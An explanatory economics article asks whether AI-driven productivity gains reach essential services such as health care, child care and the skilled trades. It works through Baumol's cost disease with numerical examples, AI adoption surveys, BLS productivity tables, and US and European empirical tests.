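# Whether productivity gains from AI reach essential services: health care, child care and the skilled trades

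## What counts as an essential service and what it means for a gain to reach it

AI has cut the cost of writing software and of much other desk work. Households also need services that people deliver in person, such as a medical examination, a day at nursery or a boiler repair. When one part of an economy becomes more productive, these services sometimes share in the gain, sometimes miss it, and sometimes become more expensive because of it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and AI has made it pressing again.

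A family might pay for a software subscription, an accountant, a paediatrician, a nursery and, occasionally, a heating engineer. If AI lets the software firm write its code with half the staff and the accountant finish a tax return in a third of the time, the first two bills may well fall. The paediatrician still has to look into the child's ear, the nursery still needs an adult in the room, and the engineer still has to drive to the house. But AI can help with the paediatrician's notes, the nursery's forms and the engineer's scheduling. The family's own pay may change too. Whether the family ends up better supplied with care and repairs depends on how these effects add up and on what "better supplied" means.

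### Two senses of "essential"

In everyday use a service is essential if a household cannot easily give it up. Someone with a broken arm does not wait for a lower price. Economists tend to ask something slightly different, namely how a service combines with everything else the household buys. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution: how readily buyers or producers replace one thing with another when their relative price changes. For two goods A and B, with quantities q and prices p, it is

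σ = −(change in ln(q_A/q_B)) / (change in ln(p_A/p_B))

When σ is below one, the two goods are complements. Suppose child care becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to everything else. With σ at 0.5, families buy about 5 percent less of it relative to other goods, but their spending on it still rises by about 5 percent relative to their other spending. With σ at 2, they buy about 17 percent less, and relative spending falls by about 9 percent. So when AI makes other goods cheaper, a service that complements them takes up a larger share of what the family spends.

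A service can be essential because it meets a need people can't give up, or because it is hard to replace with something else. The two often coincide, but not always. A household needs heat in January, but it can replace a broken boiler instead of repairing it if new boilers become cheap enough. Small children need someone to look after them, but a parent can leave a job to do it. How easily a household can switch to another way of meeting a need differs a good deal between a hip operation and a dripping tap.

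### Productivity and relative price

Labour productivity is output, adjusted for price changes, per hour worked. A heating engineer who services five boilers in a day instead of four, in the same hours, has raised it by 25 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Suppose the engineer needed 50 percent more equipment to reach five boilers. If equipment accounts for 30 percent of the firm's costs, the extra equipment explains about 15 of the 25 percentage points, and TFP has risen by only about 10 percent. AI runs on expensive equipment, so it can easily raise labour productivity by more than TFP.

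A relative price is the price of one thing compared with the prices of others, which removes the effect of general inflation. If the engineer's call-out fee rises from $200 to $220 while prices in general rise by 4 percent, the relative price of a call-out has risen by just under 6 percent. If the fee rises every year but more slowly than other prices, the service becomes relatively cheaper, and customers may not notice.

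### What households pay for these services

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the average US household spent $81,905 in 2025, including $6,470, or 7.9 percent, on health care. Most of the health care spending, $4,310, went to insurance premiums, and only $1,260 went directly to medical services. If doctor visits became cheaper, most families would therefore receive the savings through lower premiums, if at all.

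The 7.9 percent badly understates how much care costs. Health care accounts for about 17 percent of US GDP, but household spending of $6,470 across 138 million households comes to about $890 billion, or roughly 3 percent of GDP. Employers and governments pay most of the difference, which households bear less visibly through taxes and lower wages. Household spending is an even poorer guide to the cost of care in the United Kingdom, because taxes fund the National Health Service and most patients pay nothing to see a doctor.

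Child care is harder to find in the figures because it falls under "personal services". Households with a reference person aged 35 to 44 spent an average of $1,468 on these services in 2024, according to *Expenditures*, a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Married couples of all ages spent an average of $911, up from $579 in 2020, when the pandemic kept many children at home. These averages include households with no child in paid care, so a family with a toddler in full-time nursery pays much more. They also measure spending rather than price, so the rise of more than half in four years could reflect higher fees, more hours of care or both.

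Spending on home repair is similarly hard to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines it with home insurance and other costs of ownership, which together averaged $2,926 per household in 2024, so repairs alone cost less. The average also includes renters, who pay for repairs through their rent.

These services are also large employers. Health care and social assistance, the statistical sector that includes child care, accounts for roughly one in seven US payroll jobs. Many of the workers whose pay makes up the cost of care are therefore also trying to afford it for their own households.

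### Four ways a gain can reach a household

The plainest way for a gain to reach an essential service is through a lower price. For example, a clinic saves ten minutes of a doctor's time on each visit, and the patient or insurer pays less. Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a producer's cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. Pass-through may be low, because the clinic can keep the saving as profit or spend it on higher wages. It is doubtful even in software, where code has become cheaper to produce. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, report that software prices have risen and suggest that part of the rise may reflect new AI features.

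If the new features are worth having, some of that price rise pays for better quality, which is another way for a gain to reach households. A doctor may catch a disease earlier, or a repair may last five winters instead of two, while the bill stays the same. The household is better off, but a simple price comparison won't show it. Statisticians have to make a quality adjustment, correcting the price index for a product that has become better or worse. This is feasible for a boiler, but it is much less clear what to correct for in a day at nursery.

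A household can also gain through access, meaning more of the service or a shorter wait for it. For example, a patient might see a specialist in two weeks instead of ten, or a town with a waiting list might get more nursery places. Where patients pay nothing at the point of use, as in most of the National Health Service, better access is one of the few gains they could notice. But better access can raise total spending even when each visit costs less. If each visit becomes 10 percent cheaper and patients make 20 percent more visits, total spending rises by 8 percent. An insurer would count that as a cost increase, even if some patients can now get appointments they couldn't get before.

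Finally, the gain may come as higher income, which helps people pay for the service. If a day of nursery costs $100 and a parent earns $25 an hour, the parent must work four hours to pay for it. If the fee rises by 30 percent to $130 over some years and the parent's pay rises to $35, the day takes about 3.7 hours of work. A neighbour whose pay rises from $25 to only $28 must work about 4.6 hours. Economic growth can produce both outcomes at once, partly because of the Baumol effect, in which a service whose productivity grows slowly becomes relatively more expensive because its wages must keep up with those elsewhere. So it matters a great deal whose income grows. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, average income before taxes in 2025 ranged from $18,125 in the poorest fifth of US households to $286,188 in the richest fifth.

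Price, quality, access and income can move in different directions, so evidence about AI in a clinic, a nursery or a repair firm has to be judged against all four. Suppose a trial finds that doctors finish their notes sooner. That doesn't establish whether patients get a smaller bill, a better examination or an earlier appointment. The doctors may go home on time instead, in which case the gain goes to them.

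### Where businesses use AI in 2026

A gain from AI can reach an essential service only if someone uses AI, either in the service itself or, for the income route, elsewhere in the economy. The best regular source on US firms is a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of all firms were using AI in early May 2026, including 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail.

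The table shows how AI adoption in the main sectors changed over half a year. Most of the earlier figures come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note. The earlier health care figure comes from *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article. The mid-2026 figures come from CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors*, a trade-press report on the same Census survey.

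| Sector | Firms using AI, around the end of 2025 | Firms using AI, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 43.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 37.6% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36.0% |
| Real estate | 24% | 29.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | about 20% | 24.7% |
| All firms | 18% | 21.7% |

In the survey supplement that Garcia Luna describes, AI use was below 10 percent in construction, which includes much of the skilled trades, as well as in agriculture, transportation, and accommodation and food services. Firms that did not plan to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their operations.

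Health care uses AI less than the office industries but slightly more than the average firm. By 1 November 2026 its rate of AI use was 25.3 percent, against 25.0 percent for all firms, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, which suggests that AI use is highest where there is the most paperwork relative to hands-on care. The 25.3 percent covers a broad sector that includes child care, so it doesn't show how much nurseries use AI.

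The Census Bureau has changed the question behind these rates twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of firms said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the rate in early 2026 was roughly double. This difference matters for essential services because a plumbing firm that uses AI to write advertisements counts as a user under the broader question, although the advertisements do not improve its plumbing work. Such uses are common. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 52 percent of AI-using firms apply it to sales and marketing, 45 percent to strategy and business development and 41 percent to information technology.

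The other change is that since 19 October 2026 the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The rewording resulted from an executive order, which the software developer Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the first results after the rewording, the health sector's rate fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent, while the national rate barely changed. The sector's rate had fallen by as much between two surveys early in the year, without any rewording, so neither the October peak nor the fall after it deserves much weight.

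Measured AI adoption also depends heavily on whether one counts firms or workers. Allen shows that in late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted some form of AI. Most of the gap comes from firm size. In the US, 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers and have the highest adoption rates. Hospital systems are among these large employers, unlike home nurseries and two-person plumbing businesses.

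Adoption does not imply heavy use, either. By Allen's figures, only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

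## How productivity growth elsewhere raises the price of services

The Baumol effect is named after William Baumol, a Princeton economist who developed it with William Bowen while studying why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. In *Performing Arts*, Baumol and Bowen (1966) traced the shortage to the technology of live performance. A string quartet needs as many hours of work to play a concert as it did a century ago, while workers in most other industries produce more per hour almost every year. Musicians' pay has to keep up to some extent with pay elsewhere, or people stop becoming musicians, so each concert costs more to put on.

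*Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) illustrates this with Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which took four players 40 minutes to perform in both 1826 and 2010, or about 2.7 hours of work in total. Over that time, the average hourly wage of a US production worker, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.14 to $26.44. At those wages, the players' work would have cost about $3 in 1826 and about $70 in 2010, although the work itself had not changed.

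### The two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the argument into a general model. It has two sectors. In services, output per hour of work never changes. In goods, it grows at a constant rate r. With L₁ and L₂ for the hours worked in each sector, and a and b for output per hour at the start, output after t years is

Y₁ = aL₁ (services)

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt) (goods)

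Labour is the only cost, and everyone earns the same hourly wage W. The cost of one unit is then the wage divided by output per hour:

C₁ = W/a and C₂ = W/(be^(rt))

Dividing one by the other gives

C₁/C₂ = be^(rt)/a

The wage cancels out, so if prices follow costs, the price of the service relative to goods equals output per hour in goods divided by output per hour in services. This relative price grows at rate r for as long as goods productivity does.

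Suppose an hour of work produces either 10 units of goods or one hour of care. An hour of care then costs 10 units of goods. If goods productivity doubles, it costs 20 units, because the carer could have made 20 units instead. But the average hourly wage also rises from 10 units of goods to 20, so it still buys one hour of care. Care has doubled in price relative to goods but is exactly as affordable as before, which Helland and Tabarrok describe as "costlier but not less affordable".

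Care can become more expensive relative to goods without its dollar price rising. If the wage stays at $20 an hour, goods fall from $2 to $1 a unit and care stays at $20. If the wage doubles to $40, goods stay at $2 and care rises to $40. Families can buy the same things in both cases, but they would complain about nursery fees only in the second.

A service can become more expensive even when its own productivity is growing. Vincent (2026), in *You Don’t Understand the ‘Chart of the Century’*, extends the model to many sectors and shows that this happens whenever the service's productivity grows more slowly than the economy-wide wage. If care productivity rises by 25 percent while goods productivity doubles, an hour of care costs 16 units of goods instead of 10. Care is then more expensive relative to goods but cheaper relative to wages, since an hour's wage buys an hour and a quarter of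 care.

### Why spending shifts towards care

Whether households buy more care after such a change depends on the elasticity of substitution. For example, a household might work 40 hours a week and spend a quarter of its pay on 10 hours of care and the rest on 300 units of goods. The table shows what it would buy after goods productivity doubles, if its choices depended only on relative prices and total income.

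| Case | Hours of care | Units of goods | Care's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 10 | 300 | 25% |
| After, elasticity 0 (fixed proportions) | 16 | 480 | 40% |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 12.8 | 544 | 32% |
| After, elasticity 1 | 10 | 600 | 25% |
| After, elasticity 2 | 5.7 | 686 | 14% |

When care and goods are complements, a household with more goods also wants more care. Care still takes as much work to produce as before, so the household has to spend a larger share of its pay on it. It still ends up with more of both, though at an elasticity of 0.5 that share rises by more than a quarter.

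Baumol drew two gloomy conclusions from cases like these. The first is that if buyers can easily do without a service, its output tends to shrink and perhaps vanish. This slightly overstates the result for an elasticity of one, the case Baumol used to derive it. The household in the table still buys its 10 hours of care, and only the ratio of care to goods falls. The second is that if buyers insist on fixed proportions of goods and services, more and more of the workforce must move into services, and growth slows. Total output then grows at r multiplied by the share of workers still making goods. In the example, the first doubling of goods productivity raises consumption of everything by 60 percent, and the second raises it by only 43 percent.

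### How well the assumptions hold

Baumol regarded only one assumption as essential, that some activities by their nature allow steady productivity growth and others don't. He made the wage assumption to keep the mathematics simple, though he also thought it roughly true because workers can change jobs in the long run.

Lemoine (2026), in *Why Are Plumbers Paid More in the US?*, doubts that workers changing jobs explains most of the rise in plumbers' pay. A plumber can't become a researcher at OpenAI, but many plumbers could become electricians, and many electricians could become network technicians, so high pay can spread along a chain of similar jobs. Demand may matter more. People who earn more in the growing sector spend some of the money on plumbing, and if the number of plumbers can't grow much, their pay goes up.

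This route could raise the price of care substantially even if goods workers and carers could never swap jobs. Suppose that, in the care example, goods output doubles and care output stays the same. With an elasticity of one, households want to keep spending the same shares on each, so the price of care in terms of goods must double, exactly as in Baumol's model. With an elasticity of 0.5, it quadruples, and carers' pay rises more than everyone else's. With an elasticity of 2, it rises by about 41 percent. Baumol had suggested that service costs could stay down only if somebody sealed off the labour market and held wages constant, but in this example sealing off the market alone would not keep them down.

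The assumption of a single wage holds up less well. According to Helland and Tabarrok, the real incomes of US doctors and nurses roughly tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of barbers and bus drivers barely rose. In a one-wage model, barbers' incomes should have kept up with doctors', even though productivity in haircutting has barely grown. Helland and Tabarrok reply that skilled labour has become more valuable throughout the economy and that medicine uses a lot of it. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, calls this a switch of argument. Prices in health care and education have risen faster than wages, but in a model with one kind of worker the price of care can't rise faster than the wage.

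Kling is right about the model, because in the example above an hour of care always costs an hour's pay. The Baumol effect can explain why the price of care rises relative to that of televisions, but if it also rises relative to average pay, there must be another cause, such as a shortage of doctors.

Whether demand persists as prices rise depends on the service. Baumol expected higher education to survive rising fees because families see a degree as necessary for good jobs. By contrast, he noted that even the wealthy had largely given up grand houses with large staffs. In other activities, amateurs take over the work. For child care and home repair, this means household production, which is unpaid work that a household does for itself but could have bought. A parent who stays home to look after a child or fixes the tap still needs the service but no longer buys it.

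Baumol called the difference in productivity growth between manufacturing and services a matter of degree. Manufacturers can keep reducing the hours of work that go into an air conditioner because buyers don't care about them, whereas parents do care how many children share a teacher. Even so, self-service and supermarkets had raised productivity in shops, and the jet aeroplane had raised the productivity of a professor travelling from New York to California to give a lecture. Baumol claimed only that such improvements come now and then, while those in manufacturing accumulate.

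The labour-only model leaves out the goods that services buy. If a nursery spends 80 percent of its budget on staff and 20 percent on goods, doubling productivity in the goods sector raises the relative price of care from 10 units to 18 rather than 20. An hour of care then costs about 54 minutes' pay. Vincent lists this offset among the open questions, and it will be larger for services that use more equipment.

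### Other reasons services become dearer

Regulation, market power, better quality and rising demand can all raise the price of a service even without productivity growth elsewhere. Most of these could be operating at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

A rule that requires more staff or a licence raises the price of a service only once. To push the price up for fifty years, regulators would have to keep tightening the rules. Helland and Tabarrok use this reasoning against several popular explanations for rising US health care costs. Malpractice payments come to about $4 billion a year out of $3.3 trillion in health spending. Administrative costs are a burden, but if they made up 10 percent of the total in 1950, they would have to make up 82 percent today to explain the growth since, even if all other costs had doubled. Vincent adds that prices diverge in much the same way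 in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, which run their health systems very differently.

Prices have also risen for services with little government involvement. A comparison discussed at Econlib (2019) shows that shoes and clothes became much cheaper while shoe repair, tailoring, dry cleaning and hair styling became more expensive. Insurance doesn't explain the increase, because people don't insure themselves against shoe repairs. This is probably the best simple evidence for the Baumol effect. But plastic surgery, which patients mostly pay for themselves, is evidence against it. A post at Econlib reports that its price rose by 32 percent while consumer prices rose by 47 percent and medical costs in general rose far more. Surgeons' time is expensive in both kinds of medicine, so either cosmetic surgeons have become unusually productive or subsidy and regulation have added a good deal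 to the price of other medical care.

The evidence that market power raises service prices is strongest in health care. *The Causal Factors Driving the Rise in U.S. Health-services Prices* (Feldman and Pretnar, 2023) uses a model of the US economy to separate the effect of market power from that of slow productivity growth. The relative price of health services rose by 168 percent between 1960 and 2015, and by 212 percent in the model. Without rising mark-ups (the gap between a provider's price and its cost), the model's increase is 70 percent. Without productivity growth in either sector, it is 101 percent, and with neither rising mark-ups nor productivity growth, it is 9 percent. Population ageing made little difference.

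Feldman and Pretnar conclude that market concentration mattered most, with the Baumol effect also important. That ranking depends heavily on one input, a mark-up factor from earlier research that stays at 1 until 1990 and reaches 1.85 by 2005. In their model, the price rises almost in proportion to this factor. Multiplying the 70 percent case by 1.85 gives nearly the whole 212 percent. If the true mark-up had reached only 1.4, slow productivity growth would rank above market concentration. A mark-up that starts rising in 1990 also cannot explain the growth in the 1960s, when US health spending per person rose by 6.2 percent a year, its fastest rate in the period.

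Rising demand is harder to separate from the Baumol effect, because productivity growth raises incomes, and people with higher incomes want more health care. The number of US doctors per person more than doubled after 1960, while doctors' real pay tripled. Higher costs alone would normally make people buy less of a service relative to other things, so demand must have grown as well. In Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts the Baumol effect but argues that government spending greatly amplified it by raising demand for doctors and teachers.

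Quality has improved too, at least in medicine, but better care need not cost more to deliver. Helland and Tabarrok point out that treating an infection with antibiotics costs little more than bloodletting did, and perhaps less.

Better evidence would trace where the money goes. If the Baumol effect is responsible, the extra spending should go mainly to pay, and prices should also rise for services in lightly regulated, competitive markets. If market power is responsible, the spending should show up as profit, and hospital mergers should be followed by price rises that don't appear in similar towns where hospitals stay separate. Comparing places that relax a rule with places that keep it would test the effect of regulation. Testing whether better quality explains the higher prices requires the price of the same treatment, with the same result, at two dates.

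### Air-conditioner repair in an AI boom

The best-known application of the model to AI is Danco's (2025) short essay *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*. It starts from the observation that covering a hole in the wall with a flat-screen television may cost less than paying someone to repair it. Its publisher, Andreessen Horowitz, is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the optimistic reading.

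Danco's example is a technician who installs cooling systems. Data centres need a great deal of cooling, so the technician can earn, say, $150 an hour working on them and won't repair a home air conditioner for less. Apprentices who might have become plumbers choose cooling instead because it pays better, so plumbing becomes more expensive too. Eventually even dog walkers charge more. Households pay these prices because AI has made them richer. Danco says this requires total output and opportunity to grow, not just one industry. Danco expects such growth because people may use far more of a thing once it becomes cheap, as they did with computing.

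The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it treats two different causes as one. Baumol's carers become more expensive because other workers have become more productive, whereas investment in data centres raises the price of Danco's technician and would do so even if the AI inside them proved useless. Carollo and colleagues find the second kind of price rise in memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres. The $150 figure is an illustration, and the essay has no data on what technicians charge households.

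The building boom may also not reflect lasting demand. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate that a large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and notes that it typically employs only 50 to 150 people once running. The same capital invested elsewhere would on average support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman argues that data centres have so far displaced other investment. If so, some technicians would otherwise have been working on offices or factories. When construction slows, some workers could return to home repair.

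Danco also expects something like the Baumol effect inside single jobs. If software does most of a job but regulators require a person to do or sign off on the rest, the remaining work may pay very well. Danco quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who speculated that pay in such a job might rise until software did 99 percent of it, then collapse when software took over the last 1 percent. Neither offers evidence that this has happened.

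### If AI lowers wages instead

In Baumol's model labour is the only input, so workers receive the whole gain from higher productivity. With AI, they could receive less than that. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with workers whom AI can replace and two groups whose work complements it. While firms are switching to AI, a replaceable worker's pay equals the cost of having AI do the same work, so it falls as AI becomes cheaper relative to what the economy produces. The other two groups, taken together, gain.

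The effect on carers' and repairers' pay depends on whether the workers AI replaces can move into their jobs. Suppose office workers earn $30 an hour and carers $20, and AI becomes able to do the office work for $18. Office workers must then accept $18 or look for other work. If enough of them apply for care jobs, carers' pay could also fall to $18, making an hour of care 10 percent cheaper. Pay would fall through the same movement between jobs that raises it in Baumol's model. The fall would reach nursery assistants and home carers sooner than electricians, who need an apprenticeship, and would take many years to reach doctors.

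Cheaper care of this kind would not help everyone. An office worker who used to earn the price of an hour of care in 40 minutes would now need a full hour. Someone with income from shares would pay less. Lemoine's demand route would also run in reverse, since office workers who have lost income would buy less care and fewer repairs.

Care might still become more expensive relative to goods. If AI halves the price of goods while carers' pay falls by 10 percent, the relative price of an hour of care rises by 80 percent. That relative price would fall only if carers' pay dropped by more than half, which would leave carers able to buy less than before. A surplus of workers is therefore more likely to make care cheaper relative to the economy's total income, including profits, than relative to what AI helps to produce.

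Autor and Kausik (2026) give some reason to doubt that overall wages will fall. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, they show that automation in a competitive economy can raise wages while reducing labour's share of income, as long as that share starts above a certain level. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they examined, and that its decline accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Because their result concerns overall wages, office workers could still suffer large losses and care jobs could still attract many new applicants.

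Services will therefore become more expensive through the Baumol effect if AI raises productivity faster elsewhere than in the services themselves, and if enough of the gain goes into pay or into spending on services. They will become cheaper relative to total income if AI removes office jobs faster than new ones appear, if the people who lose those jobs can enter care and repair work without long training, and if customers whose incomes are still growing don't hire them all at the old wage. Both can happen at once in different occupations. For example, electricians could become more expensive while home carers become cheaper. Neither had happened to a large extent in the United States by mid-2026. Carollo and colleagues found that AI had small and mixed effects on the labour market there and a small effect on aggregate productivity.

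## What the statistics show about productivity and prices by sector

If the Baumol effect is at work, prices should rise fastest in the industries where productivity grows slowest. US and European figures broadly fit this prediction, but the test is weaker than it looks because statisticians use prices to calculate productivity.

### How statisticians measure an industry's productivity

BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), an annual release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, sets out the method. For most industries, statisticians start with revenue, divide it by a deflator (an index of the prices the industry charges) and then divide the result by hours worked:

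Labour productivity = (revenue / deflator) / hours

Suppose a repair trade's revenue rises by 10 percent in a year, its measured prices by 6 percent and its hours by 2 percent. Measured output then grows by about 3.8 percent and labour productivity by about 1.7 percent. If prices actually rose by only 4 percent, productivity grew by about 3.7 percent. An error in measured price growth therefore causes an error of about the same size in measured productivity growth, in the opposite direction. Such errors may be large in health care and construction.

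Labour productivity can also rise because an industry outsources work. If a hospital hires an outside firm to handle its billing, the hospital's hours fall even if nobody works any faster. In US health care and social assistance, labour productivity grew by 3.3 percent in 2024, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). Greater use of purchased services accounted for 1.8 percentage points of that, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP) for 0.9. The industry version of TFP counts energy, materials and purchased services as inputs, alongside labour and capital, so outsourcing alone doesn't raise it.

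### Productivity growth by industry

The figures in the table are for the US. The first column comes from a comparison of selected industries by BLS (2026), and a dash marks industries not in that comparison. The second comes from the 2025 BLS release, and the third from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026), which publishes joint industry accounts with BLS.

| Industry | Labour productivity, % a year, 1990–2024 | TFP, % a year, 2019–24 | Contribution to national TFP growth, points a year, 1997–2024 |
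|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronic products | – | – | 0.17 |
| Information, including software | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| Retail trade | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Manufacturing, including computers | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.22 |
| Health care and social assistance | – | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Education | – | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Construction | – | −0.7 | −0.06 |

The last column multiplies each industry's growth rate by its size, so a small industry needs very fast growth to contribute much. Computer and electronic products made up about 1.5 percent of the economy but accounted for more than a quarter of the economy's TFP growth, which averaged 0.65 percent a year. Nearly all of the health sector's contribution came from doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Hospitals, nursing homes and social assistance, which includes child care, contributed about zero.

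Small differences between industries in the second column mean little. The column covers a short period that includes the pandemic, and BLS has since updated the underlying data, as its *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026) explains.

Baumol's division between manufacturing and services no longer fits these figures well. Computers account for about three-quarters of manufacturing's contribution since 1997. Between 2019 and 2025, labour productivity fell in 54 of 80 manufacturing industries but grew by 5.5 percent a year in computer and peripheral equipment, according to BLS (2026). Retail, a service, has done better than manufacturing as a whole. Knowing whether the work is more like stocking a warehouse or looking after a toddler is more useful for predicting whether a service will become relatively more expensive than knowing that it is a service.

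### Pay, productivity and labour costs

The Baumol effect depends on pay rising at similar rates in industries whose productivity grows at very different rates. This is easy to check in the BLS release on service industries, which also reports hourly pay and labour cost per unit of output. Growth in unit labour cost is roughly pay growth minus productivity growth.

| Industry | Labour productivity, % a year | Hourly pay, % a year | Labour cost per unit, % a year |
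|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 9.7 | 5.1 | −4.2 |
| Medical and diagnostic laboratories | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Dry cleaning and laundry | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Car repair and maintenance | 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Restaurants | 0.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The figures run from 1987 to 2025, except for laboratories, where they start in 1994. Pay growth differs by about two percentage points between these industries and productivity growth by nine, so most of the difference in labour costs comes from productivity. Mobile phone companies are an even clearer example, with the fastest productivity growth of the 30 industries, at 10.7 percent a year, and the slowest growth in hourly pay, at 2.0 percent.

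Health care can become more productive, at least in medical laboratories. The labour cost of a unit of laboratory work has barely risen in three decades, and between 2019 and 2025 it fell by 1.3 percent a year. A machine can process hundreds of blood samples together, and the patients needn't be there. Whether patients' bills also fall depends on how much of the saving is passed on to them.

The 30 industries don't include nurseries or home repair. The closest equivalent is car repair. Between 1987 and 2025, the labour cost of a given repair rose by about 175 percent, but hourly pay rose by about 280 percent at the median growth rate for the 30 industries. An hour's pay therefore covered nearly 40 percent more repair labour by the end of the period. This comparison is too favourable because pay here includes employers' contributions to health insurance, which workers can't spend on repairs,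 and the labour cost leaves out parts, rent and profit.

The trend has since reversed. Productivity in car repair fell by 1.6 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, and the labour cost of a repair rose by about 43 percent, while mechanics' pay rose by only about 29 percent. The Baumol effect cannot explain why labour costs rose faster than pay. Either garages became less productive, perhaps because cars became harder to repair, or the deflator overstates the increase in prices.

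### The chart of diverging prices

The economist Mark Perry popularised a chart of this pattern, often called the "chart of the century". It plots the prices of goods and services in the US consumer price index from a common starting point. Between 2000 and mid-2022, the price of hospital services roughly tripled and that of child care roughly doubled, while overall consumer prices rose by about three-quarters. Software prices fell by more than half and television prices by more than 90 percent.

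Comparing these prices with wages is more useful for judging what a family can afford than the usual comparison with general inflation. Average hourly earnings roughly doubled between 2000 and 2022, so an hour's pay bought about as much child care at the end of that period as at the start, but only about two-thirds as much hospital care. Child care prices rose about as much as Baumol's model predicts for a service with no productivity growth. Hospital prices rose faster than that, which suggests an additional cause, such as rising mark-ups.

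Even with wages added, the chart gives only a rough picture of affordability, because average earnings don't show differences between families. The hospital line tracks what hospitals receive, most of it from insurers, so patients' own payments may change differently. The television line is adjusted for quality. When a new set has a larger or sharper screen, statisticians count part of its price as payment for the improvement, so the index can fall sharply even if sets in the shop cost about the same as before. The chart has no line for home repair.

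### Tests on US and European industries

A chart of a dozen hand-picked prices can't establish a general pattern. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2006, published in a journal in 2008), Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on data for US industries from 1948 to 2001. He mainly used regressions to estimate how an industry's growth in prices, output, employment and wages varied with its productivity growth.

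Nordhaus found that relative prices clearly rose in the slow-growing industries. Their output also fell relative to that of other industries, whereas Baumol had considered the case where relative output stays constant. The household example in the previous section gives the same result at an elasticity of 0.5.

Nordhaus recalculated national productivity growth with each industry's share of the economy fixed at its level in a chosen year. If industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of the economy, using shares from later years gives a lower growth rate. By this measure, the shift towards these industries reduced US productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year.

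*Productivity growth in Europe*, by Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, was published by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute in January 2026. It applies much the same tests to 16 European countries and 16 sectors, using data from 1995 to 2020, and confirms the price result. When a sector's labour productivity grew one point faster, its prices rose about 0.18 points more slowly. In six large or long-established economies, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, the figure was 0.41 points.

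Both figures are well below the full point that Baumol's simplest model implies. European producers may have kept much of the gain, or the estimates may be low because of how the test was designed. Hennessy and colleagues control for each sector's average growth over the whole period, so their estimates depend on whether a sector's prices grew more slowly in years when its productivity grew faster. The Baumol effect concerns differences between sectors that persist for decades, and this control removes most of those. Producers may also wait more than a year before changing their prices.

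Errors in measuring prices also distort measured productivity, which is a problem for the price tests in both the US and the European data. If statisticians overstate price growth in health care by one percentage point a year, they understate its productivity growth by the same amount. Health care will then look like a sector with slow productivity growth and fast-rising prices even if it has neither, and a regression using these data will appear to support Baumol.

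The wage test avoids that problem because wages don't depend on the industry's deflator. Hennessy and colleagues found no link between a sector's labour productivity growth and its wage growth, as Baumol assumed. Noisy productivity figures could also hide a weak link, so this evidence is only moderately strong. Still, together with the narrow range of pay growth across US service industries, it supports the central step in Baumol's argument, that pay tends to keep up even in industries where productivity grows slowly.

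On total growth, the European study disagrees with Nordhaus. Holding sector shares at their 1995 levels made almost no difference to productivity growth, mainly because the shares themselves had changed little. Spending even grew faster in the more productive sectors, contrary to Baumol's expectation. One possible reason is trade, since a German car maker can expand by selling abroad, whereas a nursery can't. Hennessy and colleagues warn that ageing populations could still shift more work into care. (Readers of the paper should note that it gives Nordhaus's estimate of the drag as half a point in one place and 0.05 points in others. The larger figure is the right one.)

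The evidence for rising relative prices is much stronger than the evidence for slower overall growth. This is partly reassuring for households, because care can become more expensive relative to other things without holding back the income growth that helps pay for it.

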